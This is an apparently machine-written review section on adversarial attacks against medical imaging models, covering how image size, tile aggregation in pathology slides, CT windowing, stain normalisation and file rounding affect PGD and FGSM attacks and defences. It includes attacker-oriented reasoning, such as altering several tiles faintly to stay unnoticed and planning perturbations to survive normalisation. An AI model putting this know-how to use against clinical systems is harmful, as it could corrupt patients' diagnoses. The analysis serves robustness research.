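Attacks on models that outline structures did much more damage on greyscale images than on colour ones in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025). PGD at an ε of 0.03 reduced the overlap between predicted and correct outlines from 90% to 34% on heart ultrasound, but only from 89% to 79% on a set of colour images. The paper's proposed explanation is that intact colour channels make up for a damaged one. However, PGD can alter all three channels at once, and under the linear argument, having more values to change helps the attacker. The colour images were endoscopy and skin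 photographs, so the result does not extend directly to pathology.

None of these experiments varies the image type alone. Mouton and colleagues come closest by keeping the architecture, resolution and attack the same, but their datasets differ in the number of classes and training images. A cleaner test would match those numbers, use models with similar accuracy on unmodified images, and try a series of budgets below one grey level, where undefended models have not all failed. It would also need several tasks per image type, because the kidney and gastric results differ greatly even though both use the same stain.

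## Image size: single tiles, whole slides and scan volumes

A larger image gives an attacker more pixel values to change, and under Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, the effects of those changes add up. But larger images also go through more processing before a model produces its output. Software shrinks an X-ray, cuts a slide into thousands of tiles and reads a CT scan in overlapping blocks, and each step can weaken a perturbation.

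### Does a larger input make a model more fragile?

For a linear model with weights w, the largest shift in the score within the budget ε is

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

If the weights keep the same average size as the image grows, the shift grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, so doubling an image's width and height quadruples the shift.

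Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected this prediction in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Software gives a network random starting weights, which it makes smaller where a neuron has more inputs to keep the signal at a steady strength from layer to layer. With d inputs, a typical weight is proportional to 1/√d, so the sum of d such weights is proportional to √d. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples d but only doubles the attacker's effect. They proved this for many standard networks with random starting weights. The proof does not cover ResNets because their shortcut connections break one of its assumptions. Most of the medical experiments described so far used ResNets.

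The √d rule gives a rough estimate of how image size alone might affect an attack. A greyscale X-ray of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 values, and a colour tile of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432, or 12 times as many. All else being equal, the same ε should have about 3.5 times the effect on the tile. A CT block of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels) has 884,736 values and should be about as easy to attack as the tile.

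To test the rule on trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained CNNs of nearly identical structure at each size and attacked them using PGD with an ε of 0.08% of the pixel range. Accuracy without an attack was the same at every size, but vulnerability rose with image size, and the gradients grew in proportion to √d. Copying pixels adds no information, so the extra vulnerability must have come from the networks.

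A larger image does not have to make a network easier to attack. If each pixel appears four times, a linear model can divide each weight by four and give the same score. The sum of the absolute weights stays the same, so the attacker gains nothing from the larger image. Ordinary training did not produce such solutions, but adversarial training with PGD moved the networks towards them. With stronger adversarial training, the effect of size shrank and eventually disappeared, although accuracy began to fall at about the same point.

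The rule therefore describes what tends to happen in ordinary training, and it cannot be used to rank X-rays, tiles and CT blocks when their models differ in architecture, task and training data.

### What shrinking an X-ray does to a perturbation

Reducing an X-ray from 2,500 × 3,000 pixels to 256 × 256 turns about 114 original pixels into one. If the software averages them, how much of a perturbation remains depends on its pattern. If all 114 pixels change by an amount ε in the same direction, the average also changes by ε. If each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the average typically changes by about ε/√114, roughly a tenth of ε. If half the pixels rise and the other half fall by the same amount, the changes cancel out and the average stays the same.

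An attacker who knows how the software shrinks the image can therefore compute the perturbation on the small version and copy the change in each pixel to all the original pixels averaged into it. The extra pixels don't make the attack stronger, because averaging divides each weight of the small model among 114 pixels. The sum of the absolute weights is the same as for the small image, so the largest possible shift is too.

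The extra pixels do help the attacker with rounding. A file that stores whole grey levels cannot hold a change of a quarter of a level at one pixel, but raising 29 of the 114 pixels by one level raises their average by about a quarter of a level. An attack that rounding would erase from the small image could survive in the large file.

Some resizing methods read only a few of the original pixels. If the software reads one pixel per block, the model's input depends on 65,536 of the 7.5 million pixels, so an attacker needs to change fewer than 1% of the original pixels. These figures were calculated for idealised resizing, not measured on hospital X-rays.

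Shrinking images is also a poor substitute for adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built a set of about 80,000 ImageNet photographs of 256 × 256 pixels in 12 classes and trained networks on the originals and on smaller versions. With ordinary training, the networks were less vulnerable on the smaller images, consistent with the √d rule. But with adversarial training, they balanced accuracy and robustness much better on the originals than on the smaller versions. Fine detail evidently helped them classify the photographs robustly, and shrinking removed it. Whether the same holds for X-rays would depend on how much the diagnosis relies on fine detail.

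### How tile scores become a diagnosis

A pathology slide of 100,000 × 80,000 pixels gives about 30,500 tiles of 512 × 512 pixels. The following calculation shows how much the number of tiles an attacker must alter depends on how a system combines them.

Suppose the system uses 100 tiles, each with a cancer score of 0.8, and reports cancer if their average is above 0.5. An attacker who can push a tile's score to zero must do so for 38 tiles to change the diagnosis, because 37 would leave the average at 0.504 and 38 lower it to 0.496. If the system instead takes a weighted average and gives one tile 40% of the weight, pushing that tile alone to zero changes the diagnosis, because the slide's score falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

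Random sampling can protect a slide if the attacker has altered only a few tiles. If the attacker alters 0.1% of the 30,500 tiles and the system draws 100 at random, the chance that it draws any altered tile is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. If it draws one, that tile can lower a plain average of the 100 tile scores by only 0.008. Sampling gives no protection if the attacker alters every tile or can predict which ones the system will draw.

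Many slide models learn their own weights. In multiple instance learning (MIL), the training labels describe whole slides, and the model has to work out which tiles matter. A common form of MIL uses attention pooling:

$$z = \sum_i a_i f_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here fᵢ is the list of features for tile i, and sᵢ is an attention score that a small network computes from those features. The weights aᵢ add up to 1, and z is the summary from which the model predicts the diagnosis.

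Altering a tile changes both its features and its attention score, so an attacker can increase the influence of a tile that would normally get little weight. The weights grow exponentially with the score, so the score does not have to rise very far. If all other tiles have equal scores, an altered tile gets 40% of the weight when its score is 4.2 above theirs in a set of 100 tiles, or 9.9 above in a set of 30,500.

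Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *ASMIL*, describe attention that concentrates on too few tiles as a known problem in slide models. To help correct it, they guide training with a second model that replaces the exponential with a sigmoid, a function that levels off at 1, and they drop tiles at random during training. They aimed to improve accuracy, but using a sigmoid for the pooling itself should also limit how much weight one altered tile can receive.

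The tiles with the most attention do not necessarily decide the diagnosis. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, found that removing the tiles selected by attention barely changed a model's prediction, which suggests that the remaining tiles carried much of the same information. This redundancy does not necessarily protect against an attack on a few tiles, because an attacker can go beyond removing evidence and replace it with features unlike those of any real tissue.

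### Altering one tile in a slide

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*, tested how far altering one tile can shift a slide-level prediction. They used three pathology foundation models, CHIEF, PRISM and TITAN, each with a feature extractor for tiles and an aggregator that combines the tile features into one representation of the slide. They attacked the aggregators as well as the extractors, whereas Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues had concentrated on the models that process tiles.

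They assumed that the attacker has the weights of the foundation model but knows nothing about the classifier that a hospital has trained on its output, not even which disease it predicts. Without a label to attack, the software instead searches for a perturbation that moves the slide's representation as far as possible from the original, measured by the mean squared error (MSE) between them:

$$\max_{\mathcal{I},\,\delta}\ \text{MSE}(\hat z, z) \qquad \text{with} \qquad |\mathcal{I}| = K \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

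The representation is z before the attack and ẑ after it. The attack's budget is set by K, the number of tiles in the altered set 𝓘, and ε, the maximum change to each pixel value in those tiles. In practice, Liu and colleagues picked the tiles at random and optimised only the perturbations.

They tested six tasks on five datasets, with 300 randomly chosen slides per task. In the main experiment they attacked one tile per slide (K = 1), which they equate with about 0.1% of a slide's tiles, so a typical slide must have had about 1,000. They repeated each attack four times with different random tiles. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after FGSM on one tile.

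| Task | Classes | CHIEF | PRISM | TITAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, estrogen receptor status | 2 | 87.6 → 87.5 | 83.3 → 57.1 | 85.6 → 80.2 |
| Kidney cancer subtype | 3 | 96.4 → 93.6 | 90.0 → 44.4 | 94.5 → 79.1 |
| Lung cancer subtype | 2 | 93.1 → 92.3 | 93.1 → 54.5 | 96.2 → 85.3 |
| Lymph node metastasis | 2 | 84.3 → 51.3 | 95.3 → 45.4 | 98.3 → 41.8 |
| Brain tumour subtype | 12 | 90.6 → 86.0 | 89.9 → 28.3 | 95.9 → 66.6 |
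| Brain tumour, IDH gene mutation | 2 | 91.1 → 89.6 | 88.6 → 51.5 | 92.0 → 84.5 |

Liu and colleagues' abstract reports accuracy losses of up to 20% after altering 0.1% of tiles, but the largest loss in their table is 62 percentage points. The perturbation limit, ε, is also in some doubt. They give it as 4/255 (1.6% of the range) for the main experiment. One attack in that experiment was the momentum iterative method (MIM), which takes multiple steps and carries part of each step's direction into the next. The main MIM results for kidney cancer and lymph nodes, however, are identical to those the appendix lists under 16/255 (6.3%).

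The appendix results for 4/255 are still severe. On lymph nodes, MIM lowered CHIEF's score by 21 points, PRISM's by 36 and TITAN's by 47. On kidney cancer, the drops were 7, 24 and 13 points, respectively. The 20% in the abstract may refer to CHIEF's drop on lymph nodes.

Altering more tiles lowered accuracy much more than altering one tile more strongly. The next table shows accuracy on kidney cancer when MIM altered several tiles at once.

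| Tiles altered | CHIEF | PRISM | TITAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4 | 90.0 | 94.5 |
| 1 | 94.2 | 56.7 | 79.7 |
| 2 | 84.9 | 45.4 | 65.3 |
| 4 | 78.0 | 34.0 | 44.0 |
| 8 | 71.5 | 33.7 | 26.8 |

With one altered tile, raising ε from 4/255 to 64/255 (a quarter of the full pixel range) lowered TITAN's accuracy only from 82% to 76% and left CHIEF's at about 90%. To stay unnoticed, an attacker would therefore do better to alter a few more tiles faintly than one tile strongly.

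Liu and colleagues attacked 16 random tiles, one at a time, in each lymph node slide that the model had classified correctly. The attack succeeded more often in causing false alarms on healthy slides than in hiding cancer on slides that had it. This fits the task, because one suspicious tile is enough to make a slide positive, while a slide with cancer usually has other, unaltered tumour tiles. With eight altered tiles, all three models had accuracies between 36% and 42%, close to the 40% or so that a model would get by calling every slide cancerous, since about 60% of the slides in this dataset are healthy.

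Altering a healthy tile in a cancerous slide sometimes made the model classify the whole slide as healthy, which Liu and colleagues found counterintuitive. This may have happened because the altered tile drew weight away from the tumour tiles.

### Doubts about the one-tile result

FGSM did more damage to PRISM than the multi-step attacks on all six tasks, although multi-step attacks normally do better at the same ε. This is harder to explain given the attack's objective, because ẑ equals z before any change, so the MSE and its gradient are both zero. The FGSM formula as written would therefore leave the tile unchanged. The software must have started from a slightly different image or followed tiny numerical errors, and in the second case the result could be close to random noise. Liu and colleagues do not report a control with random noise of the same ε on one tile, which would show how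 much of the damage came from the gradient.

As a defence, they added random noise of at most 1/255 to every tile, and accuracy returned almost to normal or slightly above it. On lymph nodes, TITAN recovered from 43% to 98% and PRISM from 59% to 96%. Under the linear argument, weak random noise should hardly affect a perturbation whose changes all push in the same direction. These perturbations may instead have depended on exact pixel values, which would make them fragile outside the experiment. An attacker who knew about the defence could optimise the perturbation to work under many random samples of noise, which would be a harder test than the one reported.

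Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models are more fragile, because CHIEF, with about 29 million parameters, was the most robust, followed by TITAN with 465 million and PRISM with 1.19 billion. The three models also differ in architecture, training data and training method, so this comparison cannot show that size is the cause.

### Slide models built on graphs

Some slide models also use the positions of tiles relative to one another. In *Adversary-Robust Graph-Based Learning of WSIs*, Heidari Gheshlaghi, Aryal and colleagues (2024) represented each prostate biopsy as a graph, with each tile as a node linked to its nearest neighbours. A graph neural network mixes each tile's features with its neighbours' features, and a transformer then predicts one of five cancer grades. An altered tile therefore affects its neighbours, although the mixing also dilutes its own features. To counter attacks,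 they added a denoiser that trains a new network from scratch on each graph and stops early, because such a network tends to learn the real signal before the noise.

They attacked the slides in two ways. At the image level, they applied FGSM to every tile of a slide and then reassembled the slide. At the graph level, they added or removed links between tiles. They attacked 10%, 25% or 50% of the slides, so these percentages are not the share of tiles altered within a slide. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

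| Model | No attack | Image attack on 10% of slides | Image attack on 50% of slides | Graph attack on 50% of slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph model with denoiser | 81.3 | 78.6 | 77.9 | 78.1 |
| Plain graph network | 76.9 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 73.4 |
| Graph attention network | 77.2 | 76.1 | 74.3 | 74.5 |
| Vision transformer on tiles | 79.2 | 78.2 | 76.1 | not tested |

Heidari Gheshlaghi and colleagues' model had the highest accuracy in every condition, including without an attack, and they conclude that it is more robust. But when they attacked the images of half the slides, its accuracy fell by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 2.9 to 3.1 points the other models lost.

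When five times as many slides were attacked, the accuracy loss for the model with the denoiser rose only from 2.7 to 3.5 points. If the attacked slides were all about equally vulnerable, the loss should have grown about fivefold. Heidari Gheshlaghi and colleagues also trained the model on altered samples, which may have changed its accuracy and could explain the pattern. Their graph attack is explicitly a poisoning attack, so it does not test what happens when someone alters the image of a patient under diagnosis.

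The image attack was also weak because FGSM used gradients from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs rather than on prostate cancer grading. The small drops in performance are therefore little evidence of how the system would hold up against an attacker with access to the graph model. A stronger test would run PGD through the whole system, including the denoiser, and vary the number of altered tiles per slide.

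### CT and MRI volumes

CT and MRI scans are large too, but a model that outlines organs in them labels every voxel rather than giving a single diagnosis. An attack succeeds to the extent that the predicted outlines no longer match the correct ones. *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation* (2021) extended AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, to such models. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (Malik, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) then compared six models on four datasets. Two were CNNs, two used transformers and two used Mamba, a newer design that handles long sequences with less computation.

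The models process a scan in blocks of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels that overlap by half, and the software blends the predictions where blocks overlap. Away from the edges of a scan, each voxel lies in eight blocks, so an attack has to make their combined prediction wrong.

Malik and colleagues measured how closely outlines matched with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume that two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes, scaled so that a perfect match scores 100. Without an attack, the models scored between 71 and 90. FGSM and PGD used an ε of 8/255 on images scaled from 0 to 1, which is 3.1% of the range, or about 12.5 HU if the range is a 400-HU window. PGD took 20 steps. The table shows the average loss in Dice points over the six models.

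| Dataset | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT, 30 scans | 0.7 | 21.9 | 41.3 | 56.2 |
| Abdominal CT, 1,112 scans | 1.3 | 28.0 | 47.9 | 58.7 |
| Head and neck tumours, CT/PET | 2.3 | 26.8 | 38.9 | 26.7 |
| Heart MRI | 1.3 | 28.2 | 61.5 | 33.0 |

Random noise did very little damage, so most of the attacks' effect came from how the changes were arranged. PGD did the most damage on heart MRI, but that dataset also differs from the others in the organs shown and the number of structures to outline, so the result does not show that MRI is more vulnerable than CT.

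The budget is several times larger than those that defeated most X-ray classifiers, yet PGD did not destroy the outlines completely. In an appendix, Malik and colleagues halved ε to 4/255. One CNN's score still fell from 86 to 23 on heart MRI, but only from 76 to 51 on the smaller set of abdominal scans. The √d rule, which implies that a block of nearly 900,000 voxels should be easy to attack, applies to a single output. An attack on outlines has to alter many voxel labels with the same small changes, which may explain why these models did not collapse at tiny budgets despite their large input.

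Transformers were the most robust on average, but their advantage varied by dataset. On the larger abdominal dataset, PGD lowered the transformer UNETR's score by 27 points and the CNN SegResNet's by 63. On heart MRI, the drops were 54 and 69 points. The abstract describes Mamba models as the most vulnerable, but SegResNet had the largest average loss in the white-box results.

The frequency attack from *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation* (2023) represents small blocks of the scan as sums of wave patterns and changes the strength of those patterns. It limits how much the patterns change rather than limiting the change in each voxel to ε, so its losses are not directly comparable with those from PGD.

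Malik and colleagues filtered the perturbations by frequency to find out which frequencies mattered. Low frequencies, which are broad, gradual changes in brightness, caused most of the damage from the frequency attack. For FGSM and PGD, fine detail also mattered on the larger abdominal dataset and on heart MRI. Shrinking an image by averaging neighbouring pixels removes fine detail and keeps broad changes, so a low-frequency perturbation should survive shrinking better than a fine-grained one, although Malik and colleagues did not test this.

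The later paper *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* tested attacks on only one model, CLIPSeg, and only on 2D images, so it adds little to the evidence on scan volumes.

### The computing cost of an attack

Most of the work in PGD is computing gradients. A 20-step attack on a shrunken X-ray needs 20 gradient computations. A CT scan of 512 × 512 × 150 voxels, kept at full size and divided into the overlapping blocks described above, has 300 blocks, so 20 steps over the whole scan take 6,000. The same attack on all 30,500 tiles of a slide takes 610,000. These calculated counts leave out differences in model size, so they cannot be converted directly into hours.

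Altering one tile avoids most of that work. The attacker computes the other tiles' features once, then repeatedly updates only the altered tile and the slide's representation. Liu and colleagues report that the MIM attack on kidney cancer slides took about 0.54 hours for CHIEF and 1.75 hours for PRISM, both on an RTX 4090 graphics card, and 9.33 hours for TITAN on an A100. If each run covered the 300 sampled slides once, that is about 6 seconds per slide for CHIEF, 21 for PRISM and 112 for TITAN.

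The noise defence took longer than the attack because it changes every tile, so the software must extract all the features again. Attack and defence together took about 10 hours for CHIEF, 12 for PRISM and up to 60 for TITAN. An attacker who wanted to alter every tile could save time with a universal perturbation such as the one in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025).

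## Colour, staining and grey levels

Two slides cut from the same tumour can differ in colour by much more than most of the perturbations described so far. X-rays have no colour, but their brightness depends on how software displays and stores them. An attacker might be able to disguise a change as this ordinary variation. But saving the image can erase a change smaller than the smallest difference in pixel value that the file format can store.

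### Why slides of the same tissue differ

Staining is a chemical process, and small differences in procedure change the result. *Artifact-Robust Graph-Based Learning in Digital Pathology* (Heidari Gheshlaghi, Aryal and colleagues, 2023) lists section thickness, stain concentration, staining time and temperature among the causes of this variation. Scanners add further differences in hue and brightness.

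The Beer–Lambert law describes how the amount of stain determines the colour of a pixel. For each of the three colour channels,

$$I = I_0\, e^{-(w_H h_H + w_E h_E)}$$

Here I is the light that reaches the scanner and I₀ is the light that passes through clear glass. The amounts of hematoxylin and eosin at that point are h_H and h_E, and w_H and w_E measure how strongly each stain absorbs light of that colour.

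Commonly used values of w_H are 0.65 for red, 0.70 for green and 0.29 for blue. With these, a pixel with one unit of hematoxylin and no eosin has the values 133, 127 and 191, a bluish purple. If another laboratory's stain is 20% stronger, the values become 117, 110 and 180. The green value falls by 17 grey levels, while the strongest attack in the main experiments of Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues probably changed no value by more than 0.38 of a level.

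Models can easily learn these colour differences. *Shortcut Learning in Glomerular AI* (2026) describes a classifier, trained on 9,674 images of glomeruli (the filtering units of the kidney) from three medical centres, that almost perfectly identified which of four stains the laboratory had used. This was easier than telling two laboratories' H&E slides apart, because the four stains are different chemicals with different colours. But if one stain or hospital is more common among diseased patients, a model could learn the colour instead of the disease.

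### The Macenko method

Stain normalisation converts every image to a common colour reference. A widely used method, which Marc Macenko and colleagues published in 2009, works as follows:

1. The software converts each pixel value to optical density, −ln(I/I₀), which is proportional to the amount of stain. It discards nearly clear pixels, whose colour is mostly noise.
2. It treats the remaining pixels as points in three dimensions, one for each colour. With only two stains, the points lie close to a plane, which the software finds by looking for the directions in which they vary most.
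3. It measures the angle of each point within the plane. Pixels with mostly hematoxylin lie towards one end of the range and pixels with mostly eosin towards the other. The software takes the 1st and 99th percentiles as the two stain directions, because the most extreme points may be artefacts.
4. It calculates how much of each stain best explains each pixel.
5. It rescales these amounts so that their 99th percentiles match the reference, then rebuilds the image using the reference's stain directions.

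Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues normalised their tiles with this method before attacking them. They did not test the reverse order, in which a perturbation hidden in a slide file would have to survive normalisation.

Much of a perturbation would probably survive these steps. Step 4 reduces three colour values to two stain amounts, which removes any part of the change that lies outside the plane. If the change has no preferred direction in optical density, that part is about a third of its squared size. Step 5 alters the rest unevenly. On a slide that needs 50% more stain to match the reference, a one-level change becomes about 1.3 levels at a light pixel (value 200) but 0.7 levels at a dark one (value 60).

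Normalisation might disrupt a perturbation computed without it, but it is unlikely to stop an attacker who knows the method and plans for it. Tiny changes barely move the percentiles, so the conversion stays almost the same and the attacker can compute gradients through it. *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (Hong, 2026) computes gradients through the Beer–Lambert formula, though to train models rather than attack them.

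### Training on varied colour

Colour augmentation randomly changes the colours of the training images so that the model learns to ignore colour differences, whereas normalisation makes the colours of all images alike. Hong compared several versions of augmentation on lymph node tiles, training on images from three hospitals and testing on images from another. The table shows selected results as mean accuracy in per cent over five runs, with the standard deviation.

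| Training method | Accuracy at the new hospital | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.9 ± 11.3 | 36.1 ± 9.4 |
| Macenko normalisation | 78.0 ± 14.7 | 46.0 ± 17.5 |
| Weak random stain changes | 80.4 ± 6.6 | 66.1 ± 10.3 |
| Strong random stain changes | 88.4 ± 7.3 | 76.1 ± 13.5 |
| Worst-case stain changes (CASA) | 93.9 ± 1.6 | 84.9 ± 0.9 |
| Worst-case general colour changes (AdvST) | 56.4 ± 7.1 | 31.7 ± 14.9 |

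CASA, Hong's own method, is a form of adversarial training in which the attack changes the stains instead of individual pixels. For each batch of images, it takes five PGD steps to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta_W\| \le \tau_W,\ \|\delta_h\| \le \tau_H} L\Big(f_\theta\big(I_0\, e^{-(W+\delta_W)(h \odot (1+\delta_h))}\big),\, y\Big)$$

The matrix W holds the two stain directions, and h holds the stain amounts. The search turns the directions by δ_W and multiplies the amounts by 1 + δ_h. The model then trains on the resulting images.

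Hong set the limits from the variation among 1,000 training images. A stain's direction could turn by up to 20.2°, and its amount could change by up to 98.7%, so the search could almost double a stain or reduce it to 1.3% of its original strength. With so little hematoxylin, a pathologist would hardly see the nuclei. Images at that limit may help with training, but they are not adversarial attacks, because a human reader no longer sees the same thing in them.

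Hong also claims at least 95% confidence that each stain parameter of a new hospital will fall within its limit. The calculation relies on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds how far the distribution of a random sample can differ from that of its population. A hospital with a different scanner and laboratory is outside the population Hong sampled, so the guarantee does not strictly apply.

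Another approach trains a network to recognise disease while making its internal features less useful for predicting the stain. *H&E-adversarial network* (2022) reports that this outperformed other methods on colon and prostate slides from unseen centres. "Adversarial" here refers to the two opposing training goals, not to an attack. But in the kidney experiments, a strong penalty of this kind made the model less certain about disease.

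### Does varied colour make a model harder to attack?

Hong's results show that augmentation helps with ordinary colour differences, but they include no test against an attack. Han and colleagues provide some evidence from radiology, where tiny perturbations still misled their ordinary X-ray model even though they had randomly changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of every training image. Hue and saturation changes do not affect a grey image, so in practice the training varied only brightness and contrast.

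A linear model shows why this may offer little protection. Suppose training makes the model ignore any amount c added equally to all n pixels. The weights must then add up to zero:

$$c\sum_i w_i = 0$$

But the largest shift an attacker can cause in the score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If half of the n weights are +1 and the other half are −1, they add up to zero, but the attacker can still shift the score by εn. The model is insensitive to only one of the many thousands of patterns of change available to the attacker.

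Some evidence suggests that training for stability across hospitals can help models resist attacks. *MorphGen* (2025) describes a pathology model trained to rely on tissue structure and on features that stay the same across hospitals. Under PGD at three strengths, it was more accurate than every other model tested. The runner-up had also been trained to produce similar features for related images. However, MorphGen's advantage could equally come from the guidance from tissue structure or from stability to colour. A direct test would be to train the same network with and without stain augmentation and run PGD on both versions.

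### Does colour give an attacker more room?

Pathologists see slides of different colours every day, so they might accept a uniform shift of 17 grey levels as a slightly stronger stain. But a uniform stain change lets the attacker adjust only six numbers (two angles and one amount for each of the two stains), rather than all 27,648 colour values in a tile of 96 × 96 pixels. The attack therefore cannot combine thousands of small changes and would probably have to make large ones. Macenko normalisation is also designed to remove uniform stain changes.

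An attacker could instead vary the amount of stain separately at each pixel. Every pixel would keep a plausible H&E colour, and the change would lie in the plane that Macenko normalisation preserves. For the purple pixel above, 1% more hematoxylin lowers the green value by about 0.9 of a grey level, a larger change than many successful white-box attacks needed. No published work appears to have tested such an attack.

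The closest experiment uses hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of wavelength instead of three colours. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral-Spatial Dependencies and Multiscale Features* (2026) describes an attack that uses the relationships between bands. The attack drastically lowered accuracy on tumour and cancer pixels, but overall accuracy stayed high because most pixels showed other tissue. The same attack was not tested on fewer bands, so it is unclear whether the extra colour information helped the attack.

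Colour gives an attacker more values to change. Models pretrained on photographs expect three channels, so software often copies the grey value of each X-ray pixel into all three. Suppose the model's weights for the three copies of a pixel are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4. An attacker who could change each copy separately by up to ε could shift the score by up to 1.2ε. An X-ray file holds one value for all three copies, so they change together, the weights partly cancel, and the shift is at most 0.4ε.

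When a greyscale X-ray is copied into three colour channels and the model's weights on the copies are random and independent, requiring the attacker to change all three copies identically reduces the attack's effect by a factor of about √3, or 1.7. An experiment that perturbs the copies separately therefore overstates the danger to X-ray models, and it produces tinted pixels that a greyscale file cannot store. A pathology tile has three separate values per pixel, which an attacker can change independently. This advantage comes from the number of channels and would exist even if every laboratory stained slides identically.

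### Windowing in CT

CT has no stain, but the choice of window changes its appearance just as much. For a window from a to b, software converts a value v in Hounsfield units to

$$g = \min\Big(1,\ \max\Big(0,\ \frac{v-a}{b-a}\Big)\Big)$$

The soft-tissue window from −160 to 240 HU maps 40 HU to 0.5 and everything below −160 HU to 0. Air-filled lung at −850 HU is therefore black, and an attacker could raise it by 50 HU without changing the model's input. The window protects a model from changes outside its range, although a very large change could still bring a pixel into the range.

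The window can also hide an attack if the model and the radiologist use different windows. The same 50-HU change to the lung is invisible to a radiologist using the soft-tissue window, but a model that reads a 1,500-HU lung window would receive it as a change of 3.3% of the range. Conversely, a 15-HU change is 1% of the lung window but nearly 4% of the soft-tissue window, so a radiologist who switches to soft tissue gets a higher-contrast view of any part of the change within that window's range.

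Changing the window itself resembles a uniform stain change, because an attacker can adjust only two numbers, the centre and the width. In *MedFM-Robust* (2026), Cui, Huang and colleagues included window changes in their tests and found a moderate effect on models that answer questions about images. They did not search for the window that would harm each model most.

### Benchmarks of ordinary variation

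*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) introduces PathoROB, a benchmark that tests whether pathology models are influenced by laboratory procedures and scanners instead of biology. All 20 models tested had robustness deficits, but the severity varied substantially. The less robust models could cause major diagnostic errors in later tasks. Choosing a more robust model or correcting its features afterwards reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

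Cui and colleagues tested 40 kinds of perturbation on eight imaging types. Twelve were general, such as noise and blur, and 28 imitated defects specific to an imaging type, such as metal streaks in CT, uneven brightness in MRI and stain variation in pathology. They used SSIM to set five levels of severity for each perturbation, from 0.90–0.98 at the mildest to 0.50–0.59 at the most severe. The same SSIM does not necessarily represent the same amount of change in an X-ray as in a tissue tile.

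For models that outline structures, overlap with the correct outline, scored from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.019 on brain MRI and 0.050 on endoscopy images. Colour might explain the larger drop on endoscopy images, but the two datasets also show very different things. The training method mattered about as much, with an average drop of 0.025 when all of a model's weights were updated and 0.048 with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The datasets listed for this task do not include pathology, so these results cannot be used to compare radiology with pathology.

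Neither benchmark shows how well a model would withstand a deliberate attacker, because neither includes a search for the change that most harms that particular model. A model could pass every test and still fail under PGD. If a poor result shows that another laboratory's colours are enough to make a model fail, someone might be able to cause errors by altering the staining, without computing anything. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues list physical attacks as future work.

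The terminology can hide this distinction. *PathGLS* (2026) calls a stain change an "attack vector" in a test of models that write pathology reports, but does not describe any search for a harmful stain. Its stability score also averages the effects of the stain change and a false clinical history in the prompt. A model with distances of 0 for the stain and 0.6 for the history would score 0.7, the same as a model with the distances reversed.

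### Rounding to whole grey levels

An attack computed in decimal numbers must be stored as whole numbers to reach a model through an image file. The table converts several budgets to levels in an 8-bit file and in a 12-bit file, which has 4,096 levels per channel, assuming the full range of pixel values is 0 to 1.

| ε on a 0 to 1 scale | Levels in an 8-bit file | Levels in a 12-bit file |
|---|---|---|
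| 0.00025 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 4.1 |
| 0.0015 | 0.38 | 6.1 |
| 0.00196 (0.5/255) | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.0118 (3/255) | 3 | 48 |

The largest perturbation in Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' main experiments had an ε of 0.0015, which is about 0.38 grey levels in an 8-bit tile. Rounding would remove it, since a pixel changed from 120 to 120.38 rounds back to 120. In a 12-bit X-ray, a change of the same relative size is about six levels and would survive.

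This example depends on the scale used for ε. Two details in the paper suggest a scale of 0 to 1. A doctor began to notice the noise at an ε of about 0.19 for the ResNet, which rules out a scale of 0 to 255 because nobody could see a fifth of a grey level. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also say that Han and colleagues, who scaled their images from 0 to 1, used a budget of 0.0015 in earlier work. A scale of −1 to 1 is still possible, but a budget of 0.0015 would then change a pixel by only 0.19 of a grey level, which would also vanish from an 8-bit file.

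Storing an X-ray at 12 bits may not preserve a small perturbation intact, because software may convert the image to 8 bits before the model reads it. The conversion merges about 16 of the original levels into one. If the original values are spread evenly, raising every pixel by six levels pushes about 37% of them over a rounding boundary. Those pixels change by one 8-bit level and the rest stay the same. The average change is still about 0.37 of a level, so much of the perturbation's combined effect could remain. The 8-bit tile loses the whole perturbation because its pixels start on whole numbers. Many public X-ray collections contain 8-bit copies, and an attack saved in one of those copies would have the same problem as the tile.

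CT files generally store whole Hounsfield units, so window width matters more than the number of bits. An ε of 0.0015 is 0.6 HU in the soft-tissue window and 2.25 HU in the lung window, which round to 1 and 2 HU. Both changes survive rounding, but the first becomes two-thirds larger.

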